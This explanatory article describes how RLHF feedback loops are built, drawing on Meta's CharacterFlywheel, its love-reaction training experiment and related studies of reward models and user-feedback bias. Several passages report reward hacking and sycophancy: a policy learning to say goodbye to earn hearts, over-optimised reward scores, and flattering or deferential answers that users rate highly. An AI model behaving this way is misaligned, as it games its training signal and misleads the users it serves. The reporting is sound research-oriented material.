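# Training AI models in repeated rounds on human feedback: how the pipelines are built and how they go wrong

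## How a feedback loop works, one round at a time

A language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This alone does not make it a good assistant or companion, so developers train it further on human feedback. People compare or rate its answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer can do it once, but many repeat it for as long as the product is in use. In each round, they collect feedback on the newest model's answers, train on that feedback, and release the resulting model, whose answers receive feedback in the next round.

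Engineers call the model in training the policy. A checkpoint is a saved copy of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a team can test or release any checkpoint. A round is one full pass through collecting feedback, retraining, testing and releasing. A round often takes weeks, although the developers of the coding tool Cursor have cut this to about five hours.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is one of the most detailed public accounts of such a loop. It describes fifteen successive versions of a model for social chat, starting from Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model whose weights Meta publishes. Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger invent characters, each with a name, traits and instructions, and the model plays them in conversation. Seven versions came before the public launch on 29 July 2024, and eight more followed between August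 2024 and March 2025, about three to six weeks apart.

### One round, step by step

A round begins with a deployed checkpoint of the model, and the company records the conversations people have with it. Meta gathers conversations from the public apps and from an internal interface where outside annotators and Meta's own researchers and content specialists talk to the same model.

The public stream contains millions of conversations, too many to label, so the team selects a sample. Meta's pipeline discards conversations that fail privacy and safety filters, removes near-duplicates, and then adjusts the mix so that, for example, no single character accounts for more than 3% of the sample. The remaining conversations go to annotators, who judge answers under written guidelines. An annotator reads the character's description and the conversation so far, then picks the more engaging of two candidate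 replies. The annotator may also rewrite a poor reply.

During training, the policy will produce far more answers than annotators could read. The team therefore uses the labels to fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a conversation and a reply and returns a single number, high if an annotator would probably have liked the reply. The reward model then judges the policy's answers. Meta also needs a reward model because its real goal is for people to use the product more. Usage is measured across thousands of people over a week, and no formula connects it to the wording of one reply, so nobody can train on it directly.

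Next the team updates the policy, producing several candidate checkpoints. It tests them offline, without live users, by running standard benchmarks, comparing them head-to-head with the previous version, and counting known faults such as refusing a harmless request. The team then runs an A/B test on the best candidate, randomly assigning users to the new version or the old one. Meta typically gives each group 10% of its traffic and compares them after a week. If the new version does well, the team releases it to everyone.

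The new version then generates the data for the next round, which is what separates a loop from an ordinary training run. Annotators compare its replies, and both the conversation histories they read and the prompts the policy practises on come from conversations with it. The data no longer include mistakes it has stopped making, but they contain many examples of any habit it has picked up. Such a habit can be hard to remove. To curb emojis, Nie and colleagues stripped them from the text that the reward model scored, so that emojis could earn no reward. The average count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations.

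### From comparisons to scores

Most loops collect human judgments as preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. The main reason, according to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The label only ranks the two answers against each other, so if both are wrong, the less wrong one is still marked as chosen.

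To turn pairs into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer either one is 50%. With a gap of 1, the predicted chance that they prefer the higher-scoring answer is about 73%; with a gap of 2, it is 88%; with a gap of 3, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under its scores. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other,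 the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger correction to the scores.

Only the gap between scores for answers to the same prompt is meaningful. Adding ten points to all of those scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so a 4 on one prompt and a 2 on another do not show which reply was better. The formula also gives each answer a single score for all users. If half of users want short answers and half want long ones, the best it can do is score the two almost equally, which looks the same as if users had no preference. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) accept the formula in *RLHF Workflow* as a useful approximation that may miss much of the complexity of human preference.

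Reward models also often disagree with human annotators. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of models, the reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those where they had seen little or no difference. Its average over all pairs was 63.2%. Meta's developers argued, reasonably, that the clear cases matter most for improving the policy, but as the loop fixes clear failures, later rounds have fewer of them to learn from.

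### Four ways to update the policy

Supervised fine-tuning gives the policy a prompt and a good answer and trains it to reproduce that answer piece by piece. People can write the answers. Meta collected 27,540 such examples for *Llama 2*, found that the model's own answers were often as good as the handwritten ones, and concluded that comparing answers was a better use of annotators' time.

Rejection sampling fine-tunes a model on its own best answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the team fine-tunes on the highest-scoring one. In the CharacterFlywheel version, that answer must also reach a fixed minimum score, and the team rebuilds the entire fine-tuning set from recent traffic for every new model.

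Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy while it writes. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Then the policy, already a little different, writes again. Left unchecked, this drives it towards anything the reward model happens to score highly, mistakes included. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the checkpoint from which training began:

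objective = average reward − β × KL divergence between policy and reference

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. To calculate it, we take answers the policy writes, divide the policy's probability for each answer by the reference's, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes the divergence.

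The ideal policy under this objective gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 1, scoring one point more than another answer raises an answer's probability relative to the other by a factor of 2.7. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. In practice the penalty can be so small that it hardly restrains the policy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set β at 0.001. Since the divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, the penalty seldom exceeded a tenth of a reward point, and they suspected that they could have left it out.

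Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the ideal policy to express an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both answers in a pair share a prompt, leaving a loss that a team can compute from preference pairs and the two models' probabilities. Training on this loss pushes the chosen answer's probability, measured relative to the reference model's, above the rejected answer's. Dong and colleagues note that DPO is easier to tune than reinforcement learning and needs less computing power. In its basic form, though, it learns from a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models, and that set goes out of date.

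Teams combine these methods. Meta, for example, trains its character models with supervised fine-tuning on data that includes rejection-sampled replies, then with a small amount of DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems, and then with reinforcement learning to increase engagement.

### Why one round is not enough

A reward model learns from answers written by an earlier model, and its scores are most reliable for similar answers. Training then pushes the policy toward answers that score higher than most of those in the data, where the reward model had the fewest examples to learn from. Citing the Anthropic runs, Dong and colleagues point out that the trained policy was, on average, more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times as likely as the starting model to produce the answers it gave. Annotators had probably never judged answers like these.

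Teams that check for this loss of accuracy find it. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a reward model trained on answers from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models. It agreed with human assessors on 56% of pairs written by the model its developers wanted to improve, which is close to guessing. Meta found a similar problem in production. A reward model trained on CharacterFlywheel data up to 23 September 2024 was right on 72.5% of test pairs from its own latest batch, but on only 56% to 58% of pairs from the three later batches, the last of which was from the end of December. Its accuracy on pairs from annotators' live chats fell from 60.8% to about 50%. Retraining with the December data raised accuracy on the December batch to 74.2% for ordinary pairs and 66.9% for live chats. Some of the decline may have had other causes, since the product was also changing in those months,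 and the figures do not separate these effects.

Bai and colleagues found the same failure in a single training run. They split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They used one model to supply the rewards for training and the other as an independent check. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did. This is over-optimisation, training so hard against a reward model that its score overstates real quality. Repeated rounds can make it worse if the reward model does not stay accurate as the policy changes.

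However, a reward model loses reliability only gradually as the answers it scores move further from those it was trained on. Anthropic trained its reward models almost entirely on answers from a 52-billion-parameter model, yet policies more than fifty times smaller still improved under them. Meta's developers kept public comparisons of other models' answers in the training mix for *Llama 2* because they saw no harm from them. Dong and colleagues built an iterative recipe that needs no new human labels. In each round, the policy writes new answers, and a preference model already trained on public data labels them. The resulting model did well on chatbot benchmarks, so part of the gain from repetition seems to come from new answers alone. That matters for budgets because new human labels are the expensive part. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated relabelling effective but expensive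 and slow.

### The first loops

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding chatbot". It estimated whether the user was satisfied from the conversation so far, including the user's latest message. If so, that message became a new example of how to talk. If not, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said, and the reply became a second kind of training data. The bot picked its responses from a list, so the team measured accuracy as how often it picked the right one from 20 candidates. Adding the new data to 20,000 conventional examples raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%, and adding it to 131,000 raised accuracy from 44.7% to 46.3%.

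Two of their side experiments are directly relevant to later systems. In the first, a bot that the team retrained halfway through collecting feedback beat one that gathered all its feedback in one go by 0.4 percentage points, a tiny but statistically significant margin. In the second, training the bot to imitate its own replies lowered its accuracy from 44.7% to 39.0%. When the team kept only the replies that seemed to have satisfied the user, accuracy fell slightly less, to 40.4%.

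The users in that study were paid crowdworkers. Anthropic also used paid crowdworkers in its 2022 loop, where Bai and colleagues had them chat with the latest models and choose between two answers at each turn. Roughly every week, for about five weeks, the team added the new comparisons to the old ones, fitted new reward models and trained new policies. It did not start the new policies from the old policy's weights, so gains from one round reached the next through the data. The team also kept several checkpoints in use at once because it was concerned that reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's answers.

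To test whether newer data helped, the team trained two policies with identical settings on equally large sets of comparisons, about 44,000 each. One set came entirely from the original model, and the other came in equal parts from the original model, a version using rejection sampling, and the weekly releases. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the amount of data cannot explain the improvement. The test does not isolate the effect of the weekly releases, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers had probably become better judges as the project went on.

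In August 2022, Meta put the chatbot described in *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could give each message a thumbs up or thumbs down and choose a reason for disliking it from a menu. The plan for "continual learning" was to retrain the model in large successive batches, without live updates. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the retraining. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new model's responses as good, compared with 85.3% for the original. During the deployment, around 30% of participants tried to trick the bot or sent it toxic messages.

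### What CharacterFlywheel achieved, and at what

Meta used this kind of loop at a far greater scale to train its character models. The table shows the A/B result for each version after the public launch, as a percentage change from the version then in service, with 95% margins of error.

| Version | Release date | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 19 August 2024 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.5) |
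| V9 | 11 September 2024 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.6) |
| V10 | 30 September 2024 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) |
| V11 | 25 October 2024 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) |
| V12 | 25 November 2024 | +0.1% (±0.5) | −2.9% (±2.7) |
| V13 | 5 January 2025 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) |
| V14 | 14 February 2025 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±4.0) |
| V15 | 25 March 2025 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements and V12 as the failure. Including V8 is slightly generous, because its breadth fell and its gain in depth is within the margin of error. Five versions clearly improved breadth and five clearly improved depth, which is still a strong record for one-week tests on live users. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

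Not all of the improvement came from feedback training. V9 also introduced pictures on request, and in a separate comparison with a text-only version, that feature raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as V9's entire gain. Nie and colleagues also say that model updates do not account for all of the steep rise in cumulative engagement that the company's chart shows over the period.

Breadth is the share of days in the test week on which a user engaged with the product, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the total amount of engagement, such as messages sent, averaged over only the users who engaged at all. Depth can therefore rise just because casual users have stopped using the product.

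Both measure how much people use the characters. Someone who sends twice as many messages may have found good company or may be losing sleep over it, and depth rises equally either way. Meta also tracked needless refusals, preachy replies and violations of a character's instructions, and ran safety checks on each version before release. It reported no measure of whether people who talked to the characters more were better off.

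## Choosing which feedback to train on

Whatever signal a team picks, the loop trains on it again in every round, so small faults in it matter more than they would in a single training run. There are four main kinds of signal. Annotators compare answers under written guidelines. Staff who use a model at work, such as customer-support agents, adopt or reject its drafts. Ordinary users press a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. Users also reveal something by what they do, such as continuing a chat, copying an answer or coming back the next week. (What they write in their next message is a further source, with which Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had mixed results.)

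| Signal | Volume | Delay | Main bias | Link to long-term satisfaction | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' preferences | As much as the budget allows | Days or weeks | Annotators have no personal need for the answer | Indirect, so it needs checking in live tests | Length, emojis and other surface style |
| Staff decisions | Limited by the cases staff handle | Minutes or hours | Staff may not see what the customer wanted | Plausible but little tested | Drafts that read well and cite the wrong documents |
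| Users' reactions | Often under 1% of messages | Seconds | Few people react, and mostly at certain moments | Weak but measurable | Flattery, cheerfulness and farewells |
| Behaviour | Almost every conversation | Minutes to weeks | People stay or leave for many reasons | Close for slow signals such as returning, doubtful for fast ones | Replies that prolong a chat without helping |

A team has to pay annotators for every label, but it controls what they see and how they judge it. For this reason, Nie and colleagues kept annotators' preferences as the main reward for Meta's characters. Their data from users stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

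When staff decide whether to use a model's output in their work, they have to deal with the consequences. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such decisions as training feedback at the rental company Airbnb. Forty support agents each compared two drafted replies in about 11 real cases a day and recorded whether they had adopted one. Fine-tuning on the clearer preferences raised a helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy, the overlap between the documents the model cited and those that people cited, from 0.123 to 0.109. Keeping only preferred replies that agents had also adopted raised helpfulness less, to 0.718, but also raised citation accuracy, to 0.137. Perhaps agents check a reply more carefully when they are about to send it.

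Reactions from users are free, but few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs feedback on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations in Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports 495 thumbs-down in three months from an internal assistant at NVIDIA that handled about 2,000 queries a week, or roughly one for every 50 queries.

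Behaviour is far more plentiful than explicit feedback, and people rarely buy something out of politeness. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, recommends looking at purchases, returns and cancellations. These can expose mistakes that the user could not have noticed during the conversation, though only after a delay. Behaviour that can be measured sooner is harder to interpret. For example, Meta's character team tried tracking whether the user sent another message within 10 minutes, but people do that both when a reply delights them and when it misses the point and they have to ask again.

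### Meta's experiment with love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed public test of training on user reactions. The test took place on Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, where users can press and hold a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one.

To choose a signal, the team compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for differences such as how many prompts they sent that first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If half of all users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 52%. This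 is a weak link, because a rise of 10 points is huge for a reaction that appears on one message in a thousand. It may not be causal either, since people who enjoy chatbots probably both give more hearts and return more often. Hearts were also practical to use because their meaning was clear and, at Meta's scale, there were enough of them.

The team then built a reward model from a million examples. Each contained a message, up to 10 turns of the conversation before it, and a label for whether the user had given the message a heart. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 of the million would have had hearts, so the team oversampled messages with hearts until they made up 10%. The model, P[Love], estimates how likely a message is to receive a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, both from conversations later than its training data, it scores the one with the heart higher about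 85% of the time.

Each user sees one answer and either hearts it or doesn't, so hearts don't provide preference pairs. To measure how much this matters, the team kept only one answer from each pair in a public set of Anthropic's preference data. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs.

P[Love] scores closely predicted how love reactions would change in A/B tests. The team ran ten versions of its chat model on the same 10,000 prompts, averaged the P[Love] scores for each version, and compared each average with the change in love reactions when that version was A/B tested. The correlation was 0.95. However, the team had not trained any of these versions to earn love reactions, so the result does not rule out over-optimisation.

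Next, the team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. All three used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward model trained on annotators' preferences and 0.3 on a safety reward model. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from live users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
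| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million messages, the moderate version about 1,100 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may send many. The aggressive version's gain is much more clearly above zero, with an interval of about 19% to 37%.

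Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. The aggressive version's average score was 0.25 points below the baseline's. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that annotators prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. One reason is that P[Love] sometimes penalises refusals, because users seldom give them hearts even when refusing is right. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped.

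The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone with more exclamation marks, but answers did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] did not distinguish well between factual and false answers, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

The policy also learned to say goodbye. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving. In one conversation, it answered several unintelligible messages in a row by wishing the user well and signing off. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the designers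 did not intend. Han and colleagues saw it only in the aggressive version and considered the moderate one a healthy balance, although its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but they did not test this.

### Four biases in user signals

Nie and colleagues on Meta's character team trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the chat within 10 minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up mostly agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which version was better. The team still judged user signals unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning because of four biases.

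One problem is delayed feedback. When a request is vague, the best reply may be a clarifying question, but users tend to leave the question unrated and give the thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. The reward model then learns to prefer wordy answers over clarifying questions, even when the question made the good answer possible.

Users also tend to react at the ends of chats, where flattery, thanks and good wishes are common. The reward model then credits these pleasantries for satisfaction that earlier replies produced. The farewells on Meta AI fit this pattern, and Nie and colleagues connect it to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

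The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses. If, for example, 90% of reactions in romantic role-play are positive but only 50% of reactions to generated images are, a reward model could predict reactions fairly well from the kind of conversation alone, regardless of the quality of the reply. A policy trained on that reward model might learn to turn ordinary chats romantic.

The last bias comes from earlier turns. Someone who has enjoyed ten replies may react warmly to a weak eleventh. The reward model learns to base its score too much on signs of the user's good mood in the conversation history and too little on the reply it should be scoring.

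Collecting more reactions would not remove these biases, because the new data would have them too. After these findings and the failure of version V12, the team used only the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up, and only to help rank candidate answers to the same prompt in rejection sampling. Ranking makes some of the biases less harmful because all the candidates share the same topic and earlier turns, so neither can give one candidate much of an advantage. The winner is also an answer that an existing model produced, whereas reinforcement learning can exploit a flaw in the predictions through thousands of small updates.

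However, ranking is only safe when used sparingly. In its love-reaction experiment, Meta also chose the best of four candidates, but it repeated this for around 10,000 training steps, and the farewells still appeared. The character team selects answers only once per version, but a bias in the ranking can still accumulate from one version to the next.

### Correcting for who responds

Users who react are not a random sample. Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant and 80% of them are satisfied. Satisfied users react 1 time in 100, and dissatisfied users 1 time in 20. The 8,000 satisfied users leave 80 positive reactions, and the 2,000 dissatisfied users leave 100 negative ones. Only 80 of the 180 reactions, or 44%, are positive.

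If the team knows the response rates, it can correct for this by counting each reaction once for every user it represents. One positive reaction represents 100 satisfied users, and one negative reaction represents 20 dissatisfied users:

corrected share = (80 × 100) / (80 × 100 + 100 × 20) = 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%

Statisticians call this inverse-propensity weighting. But the team sees only the reactions, and very different situations can produce the same ones. If just 40% of users were satisfied, with satisfied users reacting 1 time in 50 and dissatisfied users 1 time in 60, there would again be 80 positive and 100 negative reactions. The team has two counts and three unknowns: the share of satisfied users and the two response rates. To find them, it needs outside information, such as a survey that nearly everyone in a random sample answers.

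Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured how large these errors can be by simulating users who gave feedback selectively on a public dataset of answers, with GPT-4's scores treated as the truth. The raw average of the feedback missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models with no outside knowledge of the response rates still missed by 22 to 33 points, but with rough estimates of those rates, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points. The paper's claim that a company can get these estimates from its own feedback channel seems too optimistic, because in the example above, negative reactions outnumber positive ones by only 1.25 to 1 even though dissatisfied users are five times as likely to react.

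Unhappy users may be more likely to give feedback on some products and less likely on others. Shukla and colleagues report that they respond more for NVIDIA's assistant, but Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, found the opposite in customer support at a consumer-goods company. Customers rated only 537 of 8,880 conversations, with an average of 3.62 out of 5. When GPT-4.1 scored all 8,880 from their transcripts, the average was 2.91. The size of this gap is uncertain because GPT-4.1's scores had a correlation of only about 0.65 with customers' own ratings, and the study comes from the company whose platform produced GPT-4.1's scores.

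Training a reward model also raises the question of how to label answers that drew no reaction. Han and colleagues labelled them all 0, so P[Love] learned to predict which answers attract hearts, which is different from which answers satisfy people. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they liked it.

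The method estimates two probabilities for each answer: that the user liked it, and that the user would copy it if they liked it. Suppose the first is 80%. In casual chat, where the second might be 10%, there is still a 78% chance that the user liked an answer they didn't copy. For a factual question, where the second might be 90%, that chance drops to 29%. The method uses these probabilities as partial labels and updates both estimates during training.

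Wang and colleagues tested it on three public datasets with known labels, hiding most of the positive ones to imitate users who stay silent. Treating silence as dislike produced reward models that explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true labels. Inverse-propensity weighting alone did little better, with 6%, 15% and 59%, because in this setup it still counted silence as dislike. The new method reached 31%, 52% and 79%. It is provably unbiased only if its estimated probabilities are correct, which a team with real users cannot easily check. The simulations also assumed that users react to at least one in ten answers they like, far more often than people give hearts.

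### Annotators' priorities and users' impulses

Even if every user responded, a team would still have to decide whose opinion to train on. Han and colleagues argue for training on users' opinions. Annotators follow guidelines researchers wrote and may have different priorities from the people who use the product. An annotator can judge whether a condolence message is well written, but not whether it suits the family who will read it. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) offers some indirect evidence by comparing the emotions outsiders saw in written posts with those the writers reported. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging a chatbot's answer is a different task, but it too can depend on knowing what someone else wanted.

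The argument against relying on user feedback is that users often reward what pleases them immediately. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model different instructions and had about 400 people use it, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, an ordinary version with no special instructions 59.6%, and a strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. But participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The quality of the finished emails did not differ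 significantly between versions. Participants did not rate the strongly sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, so users may penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. Training on their ratings could still make a model less willing to correct them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real users' ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude. It used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a user's belief that they were being persecuted or scripting every message to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but it was well below average where they had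 acted on Claude's advice or judgement in ways that clashed with their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Users chose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. But the pattern suggests that users often give a thumbs-up before they find out whether the advice was good.

A reward model built more deliberately may avoid some of this. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, choosing the answer it scored highest from as many as 32 made such deference neither much more nor much less common. The model did not favour harmfully deferential answers, as users apparently did, but it did not correct the problem either.

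*Learning through Discernment* proposes trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. Users can tell whether a joke was funny or whether code ran, but they often cannot tell whether a medical claim is true or whether a message to an estranged brother will help. When users cannot check the result, a team needs expert annotators, automatic checks or evidence of what happened later.

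## Recording, sampling and protecting the data

Evidence of what happened after a conversation, such as a cancelled order, may arrive weeks after the answer that caused it, when the product may be running a newer model. The team can use this evidence only if it stored the conversation, the answer and the version of the model that wrote it. It can rarely reconstruct these details later, so it has to decide what to store before any feedback arrives.

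### What a feedback record contains

The table shows an invented record from a cooking assistant. The model wrote two answers to a user's question, and an annotator later compared them.

| Field | Sample value | What the team can find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | Record 48213, conversation 9071 | Which records share this text and must go if the user deletes the chat |
| Full context | Product instructions, version 14; four earlier messages about a chicken curry; the question "Can I freeze the rest?" | What the model had to work with |
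| Answers | A: "Yes, for up to three months." B: "Yes, but cool it quickly first." | What the annotator judged |
| Checkpoint | 12 October 2026, candidate b | Which version has a fault, and whether the data are still on-policy |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.8, at most 400 tokens | Whether an odd answer came from the weights or the settings |
| Token probabilities | 0.91, 0.34, 0.77 and so on | How much likelier the current policy is to write the same answer |
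| Kind of feedback | Annotator's comparison, B preferred | Which training methods can use the record |
| Times | Answer on 14 October, label on 20 October | Whether the record falls before or after a test period |
| Guideline version | 5 | Whether two labels followed the same rules |
| Selection | Batch of 19 October, chance 1 in 400 | How many conversations this one represents |
| Split | Training | Whether it may ever appear in a test (it may not) |
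| Consent | Training allowed on 14 October, checked again on 19 October | Whether the next round may use it |

Nobody can understand the question about freezing without knowing about the curry, so the record needs the whole conversation. Companies differ in how much they keep. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the entire conversation, but not raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat. An annotator who later reads Claude's summary of a Drive file may therefore have no way to check it. Google collects more. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, feedback on its assistant Gemini can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. The extra context makes an answer easier to judge, but it also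 exposes much more private material to reviewers.

The context also has to stop where the answer begins. If it includes the user's later "thanks, that worked", a reward model will learn to rely on such replies, which do not yet exist when it scores a new answer.

A model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it computes. The temperature setting controls how strongly those probabilities favor the likeliest tokens. If a model gives two possible tokens 60% and 40% at temperature 1, it gives them about 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5. The same checkpoint can therefore behave quite differently in two products that use different sampling settings.

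Reinforcement learning on stored answers requires token probabilities. Suppose the version that wrote an answer gave one token a probability of 0.2, and the current policy gives it 0.3. The ratio is 1.5, so training multiplies that token's influence by 1.5. Without this correction, training would give too much weight to answers that were typical of the old version. The formula that Nie and colleagues use for Meta's characters includes such a ratio because different machines generate the answers and update the weights, and their versions of the policy can differ slightly. They do not need probabilities from the live product, because their logged conversations serve only as prompts and the policy writes new answers during training.

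The team can use the guideline version to judge whether old and new labels can be safely combined. Meta kept its guidelines nearly constant, and Nie and colleagues say this is why new batches of labels did not spoil what the reward model had learned from old ones. The reward model trained with December's data included was right on 74.2% of September's test pairs, compared with 72.5% for the September model.

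### From millions of conversations to a training set

The first of three phases in Meta's sampling pipeline filters conversations for privacy and safety. Meta uses both fixed rules and models to find identifying details before any annotator sees the text. A strict safety filter can remove the conversations that went most badly wrong, which the model could have learned from. Meta adds separate internal safety data to its training mix.

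The next phase removes near-duplicates. A small model called DRAMA-1B turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The pipeline groups the embeddings into clusters, discards prompts whose embeddings are very close to another's, and keeps a set proportion of the data. Without this step, annotators would spend much of their time on thousands of almost identical greetings. But pruning also discards information about how common each request is, so a question that 5,000 people asked may end up with about as many examples as one that 50 people asked.

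In the last phase, the team uses quotas to correct the balance. It divides the conversations into groups and draws a set number from each, to match either the original traffic or a target it has chosen. In a sample of 10,000, at least 1,000 must be first turns, because a character's opening reply shapes the user's first impression. No character, however popular, may supply more than 300. The team also balances region, language, conversation length and the user's purpose, such as role-play or making an image. It also selects for prompt quality, which favours conversations that the model interpreted correctly and handled well, and counters this by selecting for prompt difficulty, which keeps in conversations that are hard for it.

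The resulting sample deliberately differs from real traffic, so its averages can differ from the true ones. Suppose one character accounts for 12% of traffic, and the model does well in 60% of that character's chats and 80% of all others. The true average is 77.6%. If the quota cuts that character to 3% of the sample, the average rises to 79.4%, although the model has not changed. If each record includes its chance of selection, the team can correct the average by weighting the records, as it can for users who seldom react. Meta draws its evaluation prompts through the same pipeline, so the problem affects test scores as well as training.

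### Finding the prompts worth practising on

A model learns little from prompts it already handles well. To find harder ones, a team might choose the prompts whose answers receive the lowest average reward. When Nie and colleagues sampled this way, they got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

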